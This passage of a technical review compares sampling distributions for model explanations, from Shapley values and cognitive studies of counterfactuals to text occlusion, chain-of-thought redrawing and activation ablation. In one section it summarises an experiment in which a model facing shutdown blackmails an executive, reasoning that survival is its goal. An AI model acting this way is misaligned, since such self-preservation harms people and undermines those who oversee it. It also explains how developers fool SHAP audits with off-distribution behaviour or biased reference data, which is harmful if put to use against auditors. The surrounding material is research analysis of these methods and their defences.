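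Marginal attributions can also be much larger than the outputs they explain. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each equal a shared standard normal value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model is $10(x_1 - x_2)$. Its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.14. But the marginal attributions are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, which each have a standard deviation of about 10 and almost cancel when added.

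In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to explain which attributes contributed to the decision. Lenders retrain their models periodically, and after retraining, the marginal explanation for an applicant could point to a different attribute even if the prediction had hardly changed. That is not a defect if the explanation is meant to describe the model itself.

Miroshnikov and colleagues recommend grouping dependent variables. If the groups are independent of one another and the method treats each group as a single variable, marginal and conditional explanations are the same. In the example with $\alpha$, the group containing $x_1$ and $x_2$ receives about $x_1 + x_2$ for every model. But grouping loses detail. In the braking example, grouping the warning with the other car's speed would leave one attribution of −0.01, which wouldn't show how each variable contributed.

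### Deceptive models and reference data

A dishonest developer can exploit marginal explanations because they depend on off-distribution inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model could base its decisions about real people entirely on a sensitive attribute such as race, while marginal attributions gave that attribute no credit. The model behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that the explanation method created, and checking its accuracy on real cases would not reveal this.

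Frye and colleagues propose conditional sampling as a defence because the conditional attributions in their census experiment stayed similar when the model stopped responding to recorded sex. But the defence relies on an accurate estimate of the conditional distribution. If a tenth of the draws are unrealistic, a model's behaviour on them can still change the average output by up to 0.1.

A dishonest company can also leave the model unchanged and supply misleading data. If a dataset has more than 100 cases, some explainers in the SHAP library use a random sample of 100 as the reference cases. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an audit in which the company selects the reference cases. The auditor wants to know how much a sensitive variable contributes to the difference between the model's average outputs for two groups.

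Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 such manipulations on four datasets. The attribution of the sensitive variable typically fell by about 90% on data about criminal offenders and bank customers, and by about half on census and community-crime data. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the manipulations.

Those tests compared the model's outputs on the supplied cases with its outputs on the full dataset, but two sets of cases can have similar outputs and contain different combinations of inputs. It would be safer for the auditor, not the company, to draw the reference cases at random from the full records. The manipulation targets marginal Shapley values, and Laberge and colleagues leave the conditional version to future work. An estimate of the conditional distribution would also depend on whoever supplied the data.

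### Marginal sampling within a realistic region

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise, ManifoldShap. In its simplest form, it draws values from the marginal distribution but discards every composite input that falls outside a region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \;\big|\; (x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \in Z\big], \qquad X_{\text{rest}} \sim p(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

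The region can contain all inputs above a density threshold, or the densest inputs that make up a given share of the data. An analyst can also train a classifier to separate real inputs from artificial ones.

Changing the model outside $Z$ does not affect the explanation. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their average outputs also differ by at most $\delta$. This guarantee does not hold for conditional sampling if $Z$ leaves out even a small part of the data, because conditional sampling can still draw from that part.

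The total variation distance between ManifoldShap's distribution and the marginal one equals the share of draws that ManifoldShap discards. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no distribution confined to $Z$ can be closer to the marginal one. By the basic bound, if the method discards 10% of the draws for a given set, the average output for that set differs from the marginal average by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

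The researchers tested ManifoldShap on two variables with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. Across 500 cases, marginal sampling always ranked the first variable higher. ManifoldShap ranked the unused second variable higher in 4% of cases, and conditional sampling did so in more than 30%. They then made the model respond strongly to the second variable outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Marginal sampling now ranked the second variable higher in more than half the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

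The researchers also built classifiers that used only race on realistic inputs and, on unrealistic ones, used two irrelevant variables that were correlated with race. On data about criminal defendants and about crime in US communities, both marginal and conditional sampling ranked an irrelevant variable first more often than race. Conditional sampling did so because of the correlation, not because of how the model behaved on unrealistic inputs. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant variable first. The test favoured ManifoldShap, because the researchers altered the classifiers outside the same region $Z$ that the method used. An auditor would have to estimate the region without knowing where a developer had altered the model.

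A smaller region $Z$ excludes more unrealistic inputs, but it also discards more draws and moves the results further from marginal sampling. A variable the model doesn't use can then receive credit, because its value affects which draws remain.

ManifoldShap also does not give contextually relevant values more weight for being likely in the case at hand. In the braking example, every combination of the warning and a stopped or moving car occurs in the data. If $Z$ includes them all, ManifoldShap discards nothing, and the average-change score of the other car's speed remains 0.011. A region covering 98% of the recorded moments could leave out all stopped cars, which would reduce the score to 0.

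## What do people sample, and which explanations help them?

People also imagine alternatives when they explain why something happened, and psychologists have modeled how people choose those alternatives. If people sample them from a particular distribution, an explanation method could use the same one. But an explanation can match the way people think without helping them, so researchers need to test its usefulness separately.

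### Keep the actual value or redraw it

Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, proposed a model that mixes what actually happened with what usually happens. It distinguishes background causes, which nothing else in the model influences, from their effects. To imagine an alternative, a person keeps each background cause at its actual value with probability $s$, and otherwise redraws it from its prior distribution. The probability of imagining the value $x$ is therefore

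$$s\,\delta(x) + (1 - s)\,p(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ is 1 for the actual value and 0 for any other. The effects then follow from their causes. The number $s$ is called the stability parameter. If it is 1, people imagine only what actually happened, and if it is 0, they ignore what happened.

When people cannot observe a background cause, $\delta(x)$ becomes the probability they infer from what they did observe. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example in which cooking bacon can set off a smoke detector, which can annoy the neighbours. On a day when the detector is silent, there is a 25% chance that someone cooked bacon. Suppose that someone did cook bacon, the detector sounded and the neighbours were annoyed. If the detector had been silent that day, the chance that someone cooked bacon would be 39% with $s = 0.5$,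 which is higher than 25% because the actual cooking still has some influence. This is a backtracking counterfactual. The model also covers interventions, and Lucas and Kemp's earlier paper, *A unified theory of counterfactual reasoning*, presents handling both as an advance on Pearl's account.

Quillien and Lucas compute their correlation score across alternatives sampled in this way. In their game with two boxes, the player drew a green ball (a 10% chance) and a blue ball (40%), and won. They estimated $s$ at 0.73, so people would imagine the green ball in 76% of alternatives and the blue one in 84%. The correlation with winning is then 0.75 for green and 0.58 for blue, so the rarer ball still ranks first, but by a smaller margin than when the alternatives follow the odds alone (0.61 and 0.25).

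In the braking example, the model's answer falls between the marginal and conditional ones. Suppose congestion turns on the warning and also leaves the car ahead stopped half the time, depending on that car's place in the queue. In the case to be explained, there is congestion but the car ahead is moving. With $s = 0.73$, congestion persists in about 74% of the imagined alternatives. The model redraws the car's place in the queue 27% of the time, and half of those redraws stop the car. The car ahead is therefore stopped in about 10% of the alternatives (0.74 × 0.27 × 0.5), compared with 1.1% under the marginal distribution and 50% under the conditional one. No value of $s$ raises the share above 13%, because lowering $s$ to redraw the car's place more often also makes the congestion less likely to persist.

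Another difference from full conditioning is that Lucas and Kemp's model samples an effect given its causes, whereas $p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$ also conditions on the variable's own effects. This matters when the automated car has a second sensor that copies the first. Conditioning on the second sensor's reading rules out a stopped car, but in the model both readings are effects of the other car's movement, so they change together. An explanation method that used this approach would need a causal model, which the data alone may not provide.

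### Games of chance

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, measured how causal judgments depend on prior probabilities. Participants read that Joe had drawn a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another and had won a dollar. They rated how strongly they agreed that the green ball caused the win. The researchers varied the chance of drawing each ball from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 100 combinations. Joe needed both balls to win in one experiment (999 people) and only one of them in the other (1,013 people).

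When Joe needed both balls, people gave the green ball higher ratings if it was rare and if the blue ball was common. When either ball was enough, both effects reversed. The ratings also changed abruptly when Joe was certain to draw one of the balls. In the first experiment, a green ball that he was certain to draw had an average rating of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the trend in the other ratings. When he was certain to draw the blue ball, the green ball's average was 0.70, above the expected 0.53 to 0.55. None of the theories that Morris and colleagues tested explained these abrupt changes.

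The correlation score, which was not among those theories, explains some of them. If the balls have probabilities $p_G$ and $p_B$ and Joe needs both, the correlation between the green ball and winning is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_B\,(1 - p_G)}{1 - p_G\, p_B}}.$$

When the blue ball is certain, this score equals 1 no matter how rare the green ball is, because Joe wins exactly when he draws green. People's ratings also stopped depending on how rare the green ball was, unless green was certain too. The score is undefined when the outcome never varies, as when either ball is enough to win and the blue one is certain, but people still gave the green ball an average rating of 0.64 in that case.

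These results do not show whether people keep their alternatives close to the actual event, since a model with $s = 0$ also fits them reasonably well. Quillien and Lucas tested this with a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and needs at least two coloured balls to win. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 5% for the first urn, 50% for the second and 95% for the third. In one version, participants saw a player draw three coloured balls, and in the other, the ball from the 95% urn was black. The table compares the correlations implied by the model with participants' average ratings, from 1 to 9, of how much each coloured ball caused the win.

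| Chance of a coloured ball | Correlation, $s = 0$ | Three coloured balls: correlation, $s = 0.73$ | Rating | Third ball black: correlation, $s = 0.73$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 5.52 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.46 | 6.52 | 0.47 | 6.36 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 5.12 | – | – |

The rules and the odds were the same in both versions, so sampling from the odds alone would favour the 50% urn both times. People favoured it only when all three balls were coloured. When the third ball was black, the player needed both of the others to be coloured, and people gave the highest rating to the rarest coloured ball. The table has only five average ratings, and Quillien and Lucas chose $s$ partly to fit them, but they didn't need to fit $s$ to predict that the actual event would matter.

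In another experiment, 357 people watched videos of a pinball-like game in which a top flipper sent the ball towards one of two lower flippers. On average, people rated the top flipper as a cause of the win at 7.11 when the lower flipper that the ball never reached pointed away from a winning bucket. The average was 4.95 when that flipper pointed towards a winning bucket, because the player would have won either way.

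Quillien and Lucas also tested two other ways of keeping the alternatives close to the actual event. One copied either the whole event or none of it. The other kept only the alternatives with the fewest changes, separately for wins and losses. Neither reproduced people's judgments, so people do not seem to judge causes by considering only the smallest possible changes. In a further experiment with 545 people, the correlation score fit slightly worse than a rival model that combined whether the outcome depended on the cause with whether the cause would usually have been enough to produce it.

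The draws in these games are independent, so a ball's marginal distribution is the same as its distribution given the other balls. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people sample marginally or conditionally, though they do support staying close to the actual event.

### The 2020 election

State results in a presidential election depend on each other, because a national swing moves many of them together. In *Causal judgment in the wild*, Quillien and Barlev (2022) asked 207 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed that Joe Biden won the presidency because he won a given state. Participants did this for each of the 26 states he had won. The researchers excluded people who had not followed the election closely or did badly on a short political quiz.

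The alternatives were 40,000 simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's published forecast and 80,000 from The Economist's. A plain correlation between winning a state and winning the presidency would be misleading, because a tiny state that always voted with the winner would have a perfect correlation even if its votes never decided an election.

To adjust for this, Quillien and Barlev gave each simulated election a twin. They redrew the result in one state from its overall probability, kept all the other states as they were, and checked whether the president changed. The score for state $S$ is

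$$\text{average of } \frac{\Delta P}{\Delta S} \;\times\; \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_P},$$

where $\Delta S$ and $\Delta P$ are the changes in the state's result and in the presidency, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_P$ are their standard deviations across the simulations. The average includes only the pairs in which the state's result changed.

The scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings under both forecasts. For individual participants, the median correlation was 0.55. States scored highly if they had many electoral votes and an uncertain result. Georgia, for example, had 16 votes, and FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 58% chance of winning it. People rated Wisconsin as more of a cause than California, although Wisconsin has less than a fifth as many electoral votes. The scores still predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for each state's electoral votes and Biden's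 chance of winning it.

The twin procedure amounts to marginal sampling of the state under examination, while the simulated elections preserve the dependence among the other states. Like the causal argument for marginal sampling, the procedure treats the new result as an intervention. Quillien and Barlev did not test a version that redraws a state conditional on the others. The adjusted scores also correlated with the plain ones at 0.83 and 0.76, so their good fit is only weak evidence that people make such an adjustment.

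The forecasts are a substitute for what participants believed, which nobody measured. Participants also gave their ratings almost four weeks after the election, when they could have judged a state's importance by how close its result was.

### Where the models fail

Rehder and colleagues tested the models on a more complicated causal system. They taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C usually causes D. Each student then made 56 judgments, including ordinary predictions, counterfactual predictions for particular mice, and ratings of causes.

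The researchers compared Lucas and Kemp's model with two new models that take a limited number of random steps away from the actual case. One changes the hormones themselves, and the other changes the background causes. A fourth model does not use the actual case.

| Model | Average correlation with a student's judgments | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's model | 0.68 | 40% |
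| Random steps in the background causes | 0.68 | 29% |
| Random steps in the hormones | 0.61 | 10% |
| Actual case ignored | 0.57 | 21% |

The two best models both sample background causes and let the effects follow, which supports that part of Lucas and Kemp's account. The stability parameter ranged from about 0 for some students to above 0.75 for others. The median was 0.26, much lower than the 0.73 that Quillien and Lucas estimated. In the braking example, both values give a stopped car in about 10% of alternatives, but their results would differ in other cases.

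All four models made errors, and even the best two overestimated the probability of D in some cases where students had to imagine that C was absent from a mouse that actually lacked B. The models allowed B to appear in the imagined alternative, but the students seemed to assume that it would stay absent, perhaps because C does not affect it. People may therefore be more likely to keep unrelated variables at their actual values than a single stability parameter allows. The best models also underestimated how strongly students credited A, an indirect cause, when all four hormones were present. The models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with average ratings of causes, but at only 0.73 on average with individual students' ratings.

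People can also treat several variables as one cause. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) found that people's ratings of a combination such as "A and B" were not a simple blend of its parts' ratings. Existing models predicted most of these ratings when they treated the combination as a single yes-or-no variable, but failed for some explanations of why an outcome had not happened. Konuk and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes sample groups of variables together. If so, scoring one variable at a time would miss some explanations that people find natural.

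### Closest or typical alternatives

The studies so far concern how people explain events. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether an explanation teaches people anything, using an online game about feeding aliens. Players chose how many leaves of five plants to feed the aliens, and a decision tree predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink. Growth depended on the second plant, but only if the amounts of the fourth or fifth were right. After every two of the 12 rounds, players saw which choices would have given a better result.

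Kuhl and colleagues showed one group the closest successful alternative and the other group only alternatives taken from the model's training data, a strict version of the requirement that a counterfactual resemble real cases. They expected the second group to learn more. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74 after quality checks, 40 in the first group and 34 in the second.

The group that saw the closest alternatives did better. Its advantage in average pack size was significant in the last two rounds, at 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. Over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.11), but it changed significantly from round to round (p = 0.017). The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they decided, how useful they found the feedback, or how well they could identify the plants that mattered. Only the group with training-data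 alternatives identified those plants better than chance, so it is not clear that the closest alternatives helped people understand the rule better.

Small changes may be easier to learn from because they alter fewer things at once. But realistic alternatives had little chance to help in this game. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the researchers trained the tree on a random sample with one-third as many examples as there were combinations. A combination missing from that sample was no less realistic than one in it, so the second group saw larger changes that were no more realistic. Players could also change each plant without affecting the others, whereas a loan applicant's income affects savings. The experiment shows that larger changes can make learning harder for beginners, but not whether realism would make up for this when variables depend on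 each other.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling distributions more directly. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, loans, income, home-equity credit and card fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short sentences generated from those values. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

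The table gives odds ratios adjusted for factors such as the dataset and the participant's experience. A ratio of 1 means the same accuracy or confidence as with no explanation, or the same clarity as the average explanation.

| Source of the replacement values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform draws from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
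| Marginal distribution | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Search for counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy. Conditional explanations raised confidence the most. For example, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of "strong" ratings from 50% to about 61%. People rated the product of marginals clearest. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy can encourage automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output.

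The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For conditional explanations, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44, which is consistent with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The reported tests also compare each method with the control or the average, not with the other methods, so they do not show that the product of marginals is clearer than the conditional distribution.

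The conditional explanations were also less exact than most of the others. The researchers approximated conditional sampling by giving more weight to nearby cases, then trained a neural network to predict the resulting Shapley values quickly. The network picked the same top variable as a slower calculation 63% of the time for conditional values, 80% for marginal values and 82% for the product of marginals. These errors could explain part of any difference between the methods.

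The task limits what we can conclude from the accuracy results. Participants judged whether a case was truly risky, but a Shapley value describes how a model reached its score, and a faithful description of how it reached a wrong score may not reveal the mistake. The bar chart also left out the sampled alternatives, so participants could not see which values would have changed the score. A more direct test of the sampling distribution would show people some sampled values and ask them to predict the model's outputs for new inputs.

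## How does the choice arise for text and for activations inside a network?

Words in a sentence depend on each other, as neighbouring pixels do in an image. To measure how much one word matters to a text classifier, an analyst can delete it, replace it with a random word (marginal sampling), or replace it with a word sampled from a language model given the rest of the sentence (an estimate of conditional sampling). Deletion requires no sampling, but it often leaves a sentence that nobody would write.

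### One word, three replacements

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) explain why a classifier labels the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. To sample conditionally, they draw 100 replacements for "forced" from BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides.

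| Replacement for "forced" | Share of draws | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | – | little changed |
| Random word, such as "of" | – | not measured |
| BERT: "familiar" | 9% | 1 |
| BERT: "cold" | 3% | 1 |
| BERT: "bold" | 2% | 0.63 |
| BERT: "warm" | 4% | 0.0007 |
| BERT: "wonderful" | 2% | 0.0003 |

The word "forced" gets little credit when it is deleted, probably because the remaining words are negative enough to keep the review negative. But at least 19 of the 100 replacements drawn from BERT made the classifier label the review positive. Those draws used only eight different words, including "warm" and "wonderful". BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a uniform random draw would pick one of the eight less than once in 3,000 attempts. Marginal sampling would mostly miss these contextually relevant words.

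The methods also disagreed across whole datasets. The average correlation between the deletion scores and the BERT scores was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Harbecke and Alt had no independent standard for deciding which scores were right.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) develops a similar method, which averages over BERT's conditional distribution despite the name "input marginalization". In the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the last comma with a padding marker lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, although a comma carries no sentiment. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.2% there, so "not" lowers the average by about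 0.001. Across 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with BERT and 0.175 with padding.

Kim and colleagues also reported that BERT identified important words more accurately, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that the test favoured BERT. The test replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, the deletion scores did better. They then removed the top-scoring 10% of words from every review and retrained the classifier so that it could adapt to the gaps. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with the deletion scores and to 76.2% with the BERT scores, a small advantage for deletion. Removing 20% or 30% of the words gave no reliable difference between the two.

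Conditional sampling also gave near-zero scores to words that were easy to predict. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot", "air" and "balloons" each a probability of at least 96%, given the rest of the sentence. Sampling therefore nearly always puts the same word back, and the word scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. The scores stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer. In the braking example, the unused copy of the speed sensor caused the same problem. BERT predicted the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, so the problem is common in text.

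Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so BERT had little distortion to correct. LIME deletes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions improved LIME slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, though the explanations did not agree better with the words people marked as important. The case for conditioning is therefore stronger when a method replaces many words at once.

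### Redrawing a step of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether a step affected the answer by having the model generate that step again from the same preceding text, then continue to a new answer. This is conditional sampling, but researchers don't have to estimate a distribution, because the new steps come from the same model that produced the original. Tabular studies on real data have no equivalent. The later steps can also change in response, whereas a word substituted by BERT has to fit the text on both sides.

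The redrawn step may simply repeat the original. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore keeps only the redraws that differ in meaning and defines the importance of a step $S$ as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T \not\approx S) \,\|\, p(A)\big),$$

where $T$ is the redrawn step, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with the original and the redrawn step. Pham and colleagues considered a similar remedy for single words but saw that it would fail when BERT is almost certain of the word, because every other word is then implausible. A step of reasoning usually has more plausible alternatives.

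*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to ideas that return later in the reasoning. In its fictional scenario, a model works as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and finds evidence of the executive's affair. Some models then write a blackmail email. The researchers redrew the reasoning until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in it. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four redraws, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. These results concern the written reasoning, so they do not rule out influences that the model doesn't write down.

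Macar and colleagues also compared redrawn sentences with sentences from elsewhere. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing. To get the redrawn sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often the model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there, including in a separate test on mathematics problems.

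| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Redrawn from the preceding text | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the first two scenarios, sentences from elsewhere changed the final decision very little on average, while redrawn ones eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing in some cases. An analyst who used only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had little influence. Part of the redrawn sentences' advantage may come from their content, which was often more specific. One dismissed a plan as "speculative", while a typical sentence from elsewhere was "But I'm not sure". The advantage does not extend to every task, since in mathematics the model ignored redrawn sentences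 most often.

Text taken from another context can have a large effect if there is enough of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt for one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning was transplanted, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's original action.

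Models seldom report that someone has edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, which detected edits only modestly better than chance even after a warning. When told that an edit had occurred, the models located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but almost never located a deleted or paraphrased one. A model can still override text without reporting an edit. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was given the start of an answer that favoured colour-coded folders, and it continued by recommending text labels instead. An inserted thought may therefore have a weak effect because the model corrected it, rather than because that kind of thought is unimportant.

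Redrawing takes a lot of compute. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that needs less. It removes a sentence, or blocks the model's attention to it, and measures the effect in a single pass. Like deleting a word, this does not replace the sentence with a plausible alternative.

### Replacing an activation

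An activation is a value that a network computes between its input and its output. In an ablation, researchers replace the activation of one component, such as a neuron or a layer, to measure how much the output depends on it. They usually want to know how the network processes real inputs, and a replacement can disrupt that processing in ways that have little to do with the component's normal role. Setting an activation is an intervention, which is a reason to favour marginal draws for a program's inputs, but the risk of disruption makes that reason weaker for activations.

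*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", which a language model should continue with "are". Suppose a component seems to carry the information that the subject is plural. The main kinds of ablation replace that component's activation as follows.

| Ablation | Replacement | Sampling distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | None, a fixed value |
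| Mean | The average activation over many prompts | None, the mean of the marginal |
| Resample | The activation from a random prompt | Marginal |
| Matched input | The activation from "The key near the cabinet" | Close to the conditional, because the rest of the prompt is the same |
| Causal scrubbing | The activation from a random prompt with a plural subject | Conditional on the features in a hypothesis |
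| Optimal | The constant that harms performance least | None, a fixed value |

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what a component represents by replacing its activation with one from another prompt. If the component carries only whether the subject is singular or plural, an activation from one prompt with a plural subject should work equally well in any other. If the output gets worse, the component carries something else that matters. Each replacement comes from a real prompt, but activations from different prompts may still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

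Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm performance. It deletes information about the actual input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a component's activation is replaced with its value on a random prompt, the component may indicate a singular subject while the rest of the network still indicates a plural one. The drop in performance then reflects the contradiction as well as the missing information.

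To reduce spoofing, they choose a single replacement $a^*$ for all inputs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_a(X), f(X))\big],$$

where $f_a$ is the network with the component's activation set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less harm on average. Its expected harm is an average over constants, and none of them does less harm than $a^*$. The constant therefore removes the component's information about the input while adding as little disruption as possible. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds it by starting from the mean activation and adjusting it in up to 1,000 training steps.

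Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary gives an apple to someone and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as using the mean. By their reasoning, spoofing caused more than four-fifths of the harm from resampling, which draws from the marginal distribution. Optimal ablation did 89% as much harm as matched inputs and ranked the components similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Matched inputs need carefully constructed pairs of prompts, which may not exist for every task. Optimal ablation avoids this by using a single constant, but it therefore can't be used to see how the output would respond to different plausible activations, and the constant may be a value that the network never produces.

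### When unnatural activations matter

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined three common interventions on language models. The first adds the difference between two groups' average activations. The second replaces an activation with a reconstruction from a small set of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in the activations carry a chosen variable and copies their values from another input. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary sampling variation would. The comparison measured the size of the shift, so it doesn't show what share of interventions went off-distribution.

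When an analyst mixes coordinates from two activations, some shift away from the natural distribution is almost unavoidable. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate of one and the second of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant and colleagues prove that such mixtures always stay within the natural activations only if every combination of the individual coordinates' values occurs naturally. Sampling from the product of marginals produces off-distribution activations for the same reason.

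A shift is harmless to many claims if it does not affect later computations. If a later layer multiplies activations by a matrix $W$ and $Wv = 0$, then adding $v$ does not change the result. But a shift can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns class A if any of three units is active and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each class B activation.

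| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions produce class A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is never active for a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would mistake the first result for evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

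As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while DAS is learning which directions to copy. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered activation and a conditional average, the mean natural activation for inputs with the intended values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the natural distribution without making the intervention less accurate. In a synthetic task, it also helped the learned directions work on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, and a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

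### A test with planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen therefore planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit activates only when its input exceeds the highest value seen on the benchmark prompts, so the models' normal answers stay the same. After an intervention, the researchers can switch the pathway off. If the intended answer disappears, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

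Each detector's score measures how well it picked out these cases among all successful interventions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of average scores across the models and two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she".

| Detector | Some units leave their normal range | Every unit stays in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
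| Limit later units to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also move later activations towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from the natural activations often did worse than chance as a detector. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one. The second detector reruns the network with its later units confined to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much support for the answer is lost. It worked well when the pathway pushed individual units out of range, the condition it tests for. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, because checking each unit separately is like checking only the marginal distributions.

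Tabular studies can show that off-distribution inputs change a score, but comparing inputs and outputs does not reveal which mechanism produced the change, whereas switching off a pathway does. The results also raise a concern about methods that filter out unusual inputs, because distance from the data may be a poor guide to whether a model is working normally.

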